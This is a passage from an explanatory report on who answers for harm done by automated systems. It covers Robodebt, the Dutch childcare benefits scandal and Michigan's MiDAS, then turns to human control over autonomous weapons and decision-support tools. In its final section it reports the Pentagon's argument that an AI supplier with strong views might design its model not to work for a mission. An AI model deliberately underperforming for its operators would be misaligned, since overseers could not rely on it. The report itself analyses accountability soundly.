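Delay also harms claimants. If a department spends a year on approvals for software that would pay straightforward claims in a day, thousands of people wait longer for money they are owed. This is a strong argument for light rules on automated grants. It is a much weaker argument for light rules on automated refusals, because someone wrongly refused in a day must still wait for an appeal. Governments could also merge duplicate forms without affecting anyone's rights. Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for data protection, makes a similar distinction in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026), insisting that simplification "does not mean deregulation".

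Rights groups reply that the existing rules are hardly enforced, and the Austrian case supports them. CK had an order from the regulator and a final court ruling, and still got no proper explanation in a dispute over a ten-euro phone contract. Few people who are refused a benefit would pursue a case that far. The GDPR also lets each member state decide whether regulators may fine public bodies, and Germany and Austria largely exempt theirs. In Canada, the Treasury Board is part of the same government as the departments it supervises.

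Larger fines would not help much, since taxpayers would pay them. It would be more effective to void the decision, as France does when a notice is missing. If skipping the assessment makes a refusal void, the office has a reason to do the assessment first. Too strict a rule would let people overturn correct decisions because of a clerical error, so a legislator might limit the rule to refusals and give the office a short period to correct the paperwork while it keeps paying the claimant.

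## Finding who answers when a public system has done harm

A court can void a single unlawful refusal fairly easily, but it is much harder to establish who answers for a system that made wrong decisions about many thousands of people over several years. Australia and the Netherlands have both tried, using almost every court, inquiry and watchdog they have. An investigator can ask the same six questions about each case: who decided, who knew, who was told, who investigated, who paid and who was punished.

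### How Robodebt created false debts

In Australia, an unemployed person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed what people had earned over a year. Robodebt therefore relied on an assumption called income averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they couldn't.

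Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while working | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
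| Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The error does not cancel out over the year. Averaging also understates what Mia earned while she was working, but she claimed no benefit then, so the department owes her nothing for that period. She needs payslips to disprove the debt, and the scheme covered income as far back as 2010–11.

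Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or short-term work. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court concluded in 2021 that ministers and senior officials should have known the method was unreliable for these workers.

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from approximately 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court's latest judgment on the scheme, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government took money from later benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave, lost A$11,500 from her account overnight even though she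 had agreed to a payment plan, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

### Who decided, who knew and who was told

Officials at Human Services devised the scheme in late 2014. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of benefits policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 a briefing included the department's view that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and told the two departments to develop the idea.

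The proposal that reached Cabinet's budget committee five weeks later did not mention averaging. It said that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed" and that no legislation was needed. The committee approved it on 25 March 2015, as one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio.

Newspapers and recipients were questioning the scheme by the end of 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services gave the Ombudsman its 2014 legal advice, along with new, incorrect advice and a false explanation of why the two differed. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it ran for another two and a half years.

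Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit appeals, repeatedly ruled that averaging a person's income did not prove a debt. These rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the department went on averaging other people's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that officials report significant tribunal rulings to their superiors and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

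The Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, finally advised in September 2019 that aspects of income averaging were unlawful. In November Deanna Amato, a recipient who had sued, won her case in the Federal Court. According to a Senate committee's account on the blog barnoldlaw (2022), the judge ordered, with both sides' consent, that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government then stopped raising debts on that basis, cancelled the old ones and promised refunds.

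### What two inquiries found about six people

A royal commission is Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. The Robodebt royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It named six people in a sealed chapter for the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) to consider. In 2024 the NACC decided not to investigate. After complaints, its inspector found that the NACC commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A deputy commissioner then investigated and published her findings on 11 March 2026.

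| Person | Post at the time | Royal commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Knew that Cabinet's paper omitted averaging and its legal problems, and did not correct it | Corrupt: intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly involved in misleading the Ombudsman | Corrupt: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
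| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Knowingly involved in misleading the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly failed to advise that averaging was unlawful, then overstated the case for it | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet, and tried to keep the unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
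| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry | Not corrupt, and not at fault for missing the problem |

The royal commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission partly answered different questions, because a minister can fail in office without being corrupt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission explains that under the convention of ministerial responsibility, an elected minister answers to parliament for what a department does, whether or not the minister is personally at fault. But the two bodies also disagreed about Morrison's conduct. The royal commission reasoned that he had read in February that the scheme needed a new law, had read in March that it didn't, and should have asked why. The anti-corruption commission replied that ministers handling so many proposals had to rely on what their department heads had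 signed. It added that if Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood the scheme better.

This last argument is the weakest. Sometimes a minister ought to ask a question even if the answer would have been reassuring, and Morrison's own department had raised the legal problem. The point about workload is better, and it implies that somebody else must have the job of checking. The commission's preferred safeguard is a written opinion from an independent lawyer, attached to the proposal that Cabinet sees. The lawyer would have to explain any error in the opinion, and every minister could see if it was missing.

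In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the NACC outcome as clearing him of misleading Cabinet. Three months later, however, Justice Beach described Robodebt as "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility and competent oversight".

Other ministers were criticised but not referred to the anti-corruption body. The royal commission said Alan Tudge, the human services minister from 2016, abused his power when he used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that Tudge did not review the scheme despite knowing of two deaths possibly related to it. The Goulburn Post reported that the commission also found a later minister, Stuart Robert, had gone "well beyond" supporting government policy in his public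 defence of the scheme.

### What Australia paid and whom it punished

The recipients' class action, begun in November 2019, first settled in 2021 for about A$112 million, on top of the refunds. Justice Murphy wrote that, given a choice between a conspiracy and a blunder, "one should usually choose a stuff up". He approved the deal partly because he saw little evidence that officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

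The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen. These allowed them to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official exceeded their powers, knew this or did not care, and knew of or recklessly ignored the risk of harm. Two claimants sought to appeal against the first settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million to administer it and A$13.5 million in legal costs. Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026 and said it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the government liable for its officials' acts. Because the case settled, no court decided whether any official had committed misfeasance.

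People who repaid an unlawful debt can claim a fixed A$1,750 without further proof of loss. Those who can prove greater harm can ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. Close relatives and partners of people who died can claim in some cases. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that funded the later litigation receives A$35 million out of the compensation and has appealed over its payout.

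About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Even if all of them had unlawful debts, more than seven in ten people with such debts did not register. The article puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, but much of that is money the government was never owed, because the total is roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements.

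No one has faced criminal charges. The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions came from its own investigation and a criminal court could not use them. Both had retired. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times in all. Those still employed received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, and nobody was dismissed.

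### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. Parents must pay part of the bill themselves. For years, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share. For example, if childcare cost €10,000 and the benefit covered €8,000, a mother who could prove paying only €1,800 of her €2,000 share had to repay the full €8,000. Under a proportionate rule, she would have owed a small part of that. The authority also accused many parents of fraud and refused them payment plans for that reason.

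From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose which applications staff should examine. The model learned from past cases and gave each application a score. For part of this time, one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The staff who reviewed applications were in much the same position as Ana's caseworker. According to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, an official reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but was not told why the model had chosen them.

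Several public bodies shared responsibility for the decision to operate this way. Parliament had passed the benefits law and demanded tougher action after a fraud by a Bulgarian gang in 2013. Ministers set the targets, and the tax authority chose the model and applied the recovery rule. The country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld that rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law had allowed proportionate recovery.

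People inside and outside the authority knew much earlier. In March 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but managers did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman publicly recommended compensation for the same group. Journalists, two persistent members of parliament and the parents' lawyer forced the matter into the open, and in 2024 Palmen became the minister in charge of the compensation scheme.

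A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in late 2020 and published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December. The report blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament itself and the administrative courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. His party won the election two months later, and he led the next government.

The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its discriminatory and unlawful use of nationality data, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The finance minister had to pay both fines to the treasury out of public money, so no individual bore the cost.

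The finance ministry itself reported the tax authority to prosecutors in 2020 for possible discrimination and extortion by officials. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation. The central state has immunity under Dutch case law, and the extortion offence requires an official to know that the money is not owed. That knowledge would have been hard to prove for staff applying a rule that the highest court had approved.

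Parents the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000, and more if they can show greater losses. Nearly 70,000 people applied, far more than the government first expected, and officials had recognised over 40,000 of them by 2025. The estimated cost has risen from around €500 million to many billions. In 2026, more than five years after the government resigned, many parents were still waiting for a decision on their additional losses.

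### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan is one of the few places where the error rate of such a system has been measured. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, with penalties of four times the disputed amount. Some accusations were based on the same mistake as Robodebt, because the software spread three months of earnings evenly across the weeks.

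The agency later reviewed its decisions and found that 85 per cent of the about 40,000 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong. Staff had taken some part in about 22,600 others, of which 44 per cent were wrong. Human involvement may have reduced the errors, though staff may also have handled different kinds of case. Even so, a 44 per cent error rate is hard to reconcile with proper human oversight.

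Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the victims could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement that year, separate from the refunds it had made. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, a small fraction of those wrongly accused.

### Routes to redress and where they stop

A person who has received a wrong decision should usually appeal first, because an appeal costs little and often has a short deadline. It can cancel a debt or restore a benefit. Judicial review, in which a court examines whether the authority acted lawfully, can also strike down the policy behind the decision. But someone has to bring the case, and the government can avoid a ruling by conceding to each person who does. Courts can also be wrong for years. Dutch parents who appealed against the recovery rule before October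 2019 lost, and officials took their defeats as a reason to think the rule was sound.

An appeal doesn't normally compensate anyone for a lost home or a breakdown, so a person who wants compensation has to sue the state or wait for a compensation scheme. A misfeasance claim requires proof of what officials knew, and the officials usually hold that evidence. In the EU, a data protection claim may be easier. Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim for financial and emotional harm caused by a breach, and it applies to public bodies. If Ana's refusal broke the ban on automated decisions, she could claim for her losses without proving that anyone was dishonest, although she would still have to prove the losses.

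Inquiries are better at uncovering facts because they can compel officials to give evidence and produce documents, but they cannot award damages or convict anyone. In Australia, the inquiry made the later settlement possible, so claimants who settle before an inquiry reports may accept too little. Prosecutors may be unable to use the best evidence of wrongdoing at a trial, because investigators can force an official to answer only on the basis that the answers normally can't be used to convict that official. An authority that wants to keep prosecution possible needs to secure the emails and memos before it compels anyone to speak.

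Disciplinary action requires less proof than a criminal trial, but it works poorly against people who have already left their jobs. The Royal Commission recommended changing the law so that the Public Service Commissioner could investigate former agency heads and publicly declare that they had broken the rules. This would damage their reputations, but those who had retired could no longer be demoted.

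### Product liability and purely financial harm

If the software was defective, suing its manufacturer might seem simpler than suing the state. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It makes manufacturers strictly liable. Courts can order them to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective in difficult technical cases.

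However, the directive does not cover purely financial loss. Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. According to the recitals, which explain the text, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. Ana could not use the directive to recover her allowance from the supplier, and neither Mia's false debt nor the Dutch reclaims would qualify for compensation.

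Ana's one possible claim is for personal injury, which includes "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. If the refusal made her clinically depressed, she could try to claim for the illness and for earnings she lost because of it. The supplier could not reduce its liability just because the benefits office had also contributed to the harm. But she would have to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and it isn't clear that a bad estimate of who lives with a partner is a safety defect. A Robodebt claim would be even harder, because the software did the calculation the department wanted.

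A second proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive of September 2022, might have helped more. It would have made fault-based claims under national law easier by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. It did not restrict the types of damage, so it could have helped with financial losses wherever national law compensates them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. People with purely financial losses therefore depend on national liability law and the GDPR.

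### Whether the fault lay in automation

Defenders of automation can reasonably object that these were failures of law and policy. Averaging can be done on a pocket calculator. The Dutch model only selected files, while people applied the recovery rule and judges approved it. On this view, a government that banned algorithms but kept the same rules would have done the same harm by hand.

The Dutch case supports much of this. The recovery rule accounts for most of the scale of the harm, and the model helped determine who suffered it. If the authority had kept the rule but chosen files at random, it would still have ruined families over small shortfalls. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents owed, it would still have discriminated by checking some groups more, but far fewer people would have lost everything.

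The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that, before Robodebt, officials had long used averaging "as a last resort", after a compliance officer had looked for better evidence from employers and others. Robodebt dropped that search. Some officials honestly believed that this changed nothing in principle, but the search had protected people like Mia. It was also expensive. Human Services planned 866,857 interventions, with savings of about A$1 billion. Averaging could be done without automation, but the commission concluded that only automatic averaging could have achieved the projected savings.

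Automation also lowered the cost of making false accusations. An officer who has to telephone employers before raising each debt has a reason to drop weak cases. When a letter costs almost nothing to send and the recipient has to disprove the debt, the department can make money even if many letters are wrong. A minister or auditor could have spotted this in 2015, without understanding any code, by asking what the compliance officers used to do and who would do it now.

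The objection also affects who should answer. If the harm comes from a rule, the ministers and legislators who made it are the right people to question, and blaming the software lets them avoid responsibility. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal, but Rutte was back in office within a year, and a collective resignation doesn't settle which minister ignored which warning. Institutions in all three countries have paid the people harmed, mostly years late and under pressure from courts, journalists or inquiries.

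Personal accountability has been the narrowest kind. Both of Australia's corruption findings are against officials for misleading other officials, not for the harm done to recipients. This focus is understandable, because it is hard to prove that one person caused 433,000 unlawful debts, but an investigator can compare what an official knew with what the official told the Ombudsman. The royal commission therefore recommended a legal duty on agency heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman's investigations. If Social Services had handed over its 2014 advice with an honest explanation, the Ombudsman might have stopped the scheme in 2017.

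## Assigning responsibility before a military system is used

Robodebt's victims could get their money back, but nobody can undo a mistaken air strike. Investigators often cannot reach the site of a strike, and the armed force that carried it out holds most of the evidence. An armed force therefore has to decide who is responsible for a system, and give that person the means to control it, before anyone uses it.

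### Two systems and two kinds of approval

Suppose an officer, Major Holt, has to stop rocket fire from the edge of a town. She has two new tools. One is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area searching for rocket-launcher trucks and dives on any it recognises. The other is software that combines satellite images, intercepted calls and old reports, and flags a warehouse as a possible store for the rockets.

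The munition is an autonomous weapon under US Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select targets and attack them by itself after someone has activated it. Weapons that an operator watches and can override also count. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is too general to count as a specific group, so the same missile could be semi-autonomous when its crew fires it at a tank they have found, and autonomous when they send it to look for any tank of that model. The classification depends on whether an operator or the weapon selects the target, and has little to do with how sophisticated the weapon is.

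The warehouse software is a decision-support system. It fires nothing, and the strike it leads to could come from a fifty-year-old howitzer.

Holt has to approve the use of either tool, but she approves different things. When she launches the munition, she approves an attack on a kind of target, in a certain area, for a certain time. She doesn't know which truck it will hit, or whether it will hit one at all, so she needs to know how the munition behaves and what else is on the roads. When she approves the strike on the warehouse, she knows exactly what the shell will hit but perhaps not why the software chose it, so she needs the underlying evidence and enough time to check it.

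Human approval of individual targets can easily become a formality. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person whom software called Lavender proposed as a target, often checking only that the person was male. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If Abraham's sources were right, a human approved every target but rarely assessed whether the person was a legitimate one.

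Rules on autonomous weapons may not cover this software. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, including targeting functions built into a weapon, so it arguably doesn't cover a program that only sends a headquarters a list of buildings. The munition would then get more scrutiny than the software, although one error in the software's data could send many weapons to the wrong place.

### Where the law requires a judgement

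American and NATO forces plan strikes in a cycle of six stages. The rules on precautions in the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), apply at particular points in this cycle, although the cycle itself is not part of that law. The fullest statement of these rules is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It places the duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic principles as customary law.

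| Stage | In the case of the warehouse | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting aims | The commander orders an end to the rocket fire and lists places nobody may strike | Whether the orders are lawful |
| 2. Developing targets | The software proposes the warehouse and analysts examine it | Whether it is a military objective, after doing everything feasible to verify this |
| 3. Choosing the weapon | Staff compare weapons, angles and times of day | Which feasible option would harm civilians least |
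| 4. Deciding | Holt approves or rejects the strike | Whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage |
| 5. Carrying it out | A crew watches the site and fires | Whether to warn civilians, and whether new information means calling off the strike |
| 6. Assessing | Analysts study the damage | Whether there are signs of a violation to report |

Software can help at every stage, for example by estimating how far a blast would reach. Lawyers disagree about whether a human must personally make each judgement about each target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets the rules as binding people, who cannot hand the decisions over to a machine. The Pentagon's law of war manual also says the duties bind people, but concludes from this that the weapon need not make any legal determination. It therefore allows commanders to use a weapon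 that selects targets, provided they comply with the law. Under both interpretations, Holt is responsible for the launch.

The munition finds its particular truck after Holt has made her decision, so she has to judge in advance every truck it might find. This is fairly easy at stage 2, since a rocket launcher is nearly always a military objective, but much harder at stage 4, where the answer depends on who is standing next to the launcher when the munition finds it. If she cannot recall the munition, she also has to deal with stage 5 in advance, by launching it only where she has good reason to think she won't need to call it off.

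### Meaningful human control

What Holt needs is usually called meaningful human control. A British organisation called Article 36, named after the protocol's article on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase into the weapons debate in 2013, in a paper on UK policy. It wanted humans to have this control over individual attacks, not only over the decision to send a weapon into a war. In 2016 it listed what this would involve: predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. The phrase spread quickly, perhaps because states could endorse it without agreeing on how much control is meaningful.

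In "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more exactly by setting two conditions for it.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Holt has a reason not to hit a launcher parked beside a hospital. If the munition can recognise launchers but not hospitals, it fails to track that reason, even if she watches a live video of the dive and cannot stop it. She could meet the condition by choosing an area with no hospital, because the munition and its orders would then together respond to her reason.

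The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use both understands what the system can do and appreciates that they are morally responsible for its effects. Suppose an engineer at the manufacturer knows that the munition confuses launchers with logging trucks, but Holt, who accepts responsibility for the launch, does not. Tracing fails because the understanding and the responsibility lie with different people. Briefing Holt about the confusion would be enough to meet the condition.

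Under these conditions, a weapon may attack without a person approving each shot, and control can be lacking even when a person does approve each shot. The conditions do not specify how many of Holt's reasons the munition must track, and no weapon tracks all of them.

The United States has long objected to the word "control". In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, it pointed out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a weapon's recommendations controls every strike but exercises little judgement. This is a good criticism of the kind of approval Abraham described. The United States preferred to ask whether the machine carries out the commander's intentions, which is closer to tracking than the dispute over the word "control" suggests.

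### What to settle before first use

A legal review comes first. Article 36 of the protocol requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". For Holt's munition, the reviewers would check whether a treaty bans it, whether a user can direct it at a specific military objective and whether its effects can be limited. They might approve it for open country and forbid it in towns. The protocol has more than 170 parties, but only a minority are known to have a standing review procedure, and they rarely publish the results. The United States conducts these reviews under its own policy.

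A legal review covers only the version of a weapon that the lawyers examined. If an update lets a munition recognise fuel trucks as well as launchers, the old approval shouldn't carry over. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when changes make a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment substantially different from what officials approved.

The lawyers also depend on the testers, because they need to know how often the munition picks the wrong truck before they can judge whether a user can direct it properly. The directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, since an enemy who learns how the munition identifies targets will paint decoys. It also requires testers to look for unexpected behaviour and to test again after changes. Holt would learn little from a test range with twenty launchers and no logging trucks, because the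 tests could not show how often the munition mistakes a logging truck for a launcher.

Testing gives an error rate, and the limits on a mission determine how much harm the errors do. Suppose the munition mistakes one civilian truck in a thousand for a launcher. If it searches 100 square kilometres for half an hour, finds no real launcher and sees 50 civilian trucks, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. If Holt lets it search four times the area for four times as long, it may see 800 trucks, and the chance rises to about 55 per cent with the same software. This assumes that mistakes are independent. In practice the munition may mistake every truck of a certain make for a launcher, so the risk could be far higher on a road that loggers use.

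Holt can also limit the number of engagements and the type of target, by specifying launchers rather than "vehicles near the launch site". If she sends ten munitions with permission for one attack between them, a systematic error would destroy one logging truck instead of ten. The directive leaves commanders to set the specific limits, but it requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if they cannot, to stop or get more input from the operator.

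The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have learned what the system can do, and to ensure that operators and their commanders understand its limits. The experiments in which West Point cadets identified aircraft suggest that this training should include identifying launchers without the system's help, so that Holt's staff can form their own judgement and compare it with the system's.

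The next step is to specify who in the chain of command is responsible, and when. The directive gives duties to those who authorise the use of these weapons, those who direct it and those who operate them. On a given night these might be a colonel, Holt and a sergeant, and a written order should state which of them set the search area, who can stop the munition, and who takes over when Holt goes off shift. The order should also state what the munition does if it loses its radio link, because otherwise a programmer will in effect have made that decision.

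Investigators will later need a record of the software version, the search area and time limit, what the sensors showed, who approved what and when, and any ignored warnings. For the warehouse, they will also need the evidence as Holt saw it that evening, because she will look careless if they judge her by a database that staff have since corrected. The directive requires technology and data that relevant personnel can audit, but it doesn't list what a unit must record about each strike. An army that wants to judge Holt fairly should write that list itself.

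### The American directive and its revision

Directive 3000.09 is best known for requiring that a weapon's design leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Holt can exercise her judgement by choosing where and when the weapon operates.

The directive controls autonomous weapons mainly through review by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it is fielded. Some weapons are exempt, notably supervised systems that strike missiles and other objects to defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden attacks. The directive doesn't forbid autonomous weapons that target people, but they would need the senior approvals.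 The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires annual reviews of the directive and criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. It keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but for a specific set of obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. On weapons, it requires only that the new directive ensure AI systems respect the chain of command and remain consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which includes reliability and controllability.

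A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of rewriting the directive quickly, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved a bill with its own rules. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would put human judgement and some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress, though it doesn't define that judgement. Putting the rules in a statute would still matter, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive without anyone's approval.

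According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report relaying *The Washington Post*, the government had published no new version by late September. None appears to have come out since, so the 2023 text is still the public policy three months after the deadline for replacing it.

The Pentagon has meanwhile moved quickly to buy and organise such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets a timetable for putting the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Pentagon wants to nominate the commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. The memo's mission statement is about building and sustaining large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, so it is unclear whether the commander would also answer for how other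 commands use them, and Congress could ask the nominee about this.

An October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, found that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (reported in Eisner, 2026). The projects it surveyed included software for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

### Britain, China and Australia

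British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that this could mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so Holt could probably use her munition in the British army too. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. The ministry's more detailed rules, Joint Service Publication 936, followed in November 2024. They require defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical and safe use of AI, so an investigator would at least have someone to question.

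In 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control for the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn to do more than humans expect. Since China presented the features together, a weapon with an off switch would seem to fall outside the ban, and Holt's munition almost certainly would. Most commanders would have no use for a weapon with all five features, and it would already be largely illegal. In 2022 China proposed distinguishing "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which states could use under the ordinary law of war. It has published nothing comparable to the American directive, so outsiders cannot tell who in its army would have to approve a weapon.

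In 2019, Australia described its approach as a "system of control", a series of checks that begins with law and design, continues through testing, training and rules of engagement, and ends with evaluation after use. This avoids relying on one person at the last moment, but each official can assume that somebody else's check will catch the problem. An article on The Cove, the Australian army's professional education site, describes Australia's position as permissive in form and notes that the country was not among the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025.

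Under the British, American and Australian positions, a commander can exercise judgement before launch instead of at the moment of attack. This is defensible as long as the commander knows the error rate and keeps tight limits on the system's use. An officer can't work out how tight those limits should be from a sentence about "appropriate" judgement or involvement, so the real policy is in the test results and the orders for each mission, most of which are secret.

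### What a supplier can control

The company that makes Holt's software knows things about it that she doesn't. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether a company may also restrict how the military uses its software.

The US military began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the later ruling, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of War, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's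 chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

The government's case starts with accountability for the use of force. Officers answer to their superiors, and through them to an elected president and Congress. The government argued that if a contract forbids something the law allows, a private company is setting part of the country's military policy, and voters cannot remove it. It also argued that it could not rely on such a supplier, because a commander who has planned an operation around a model needs it to work, and a company with strong views about the mission might design it not to. The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the designation. MeriTalk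 reports that the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

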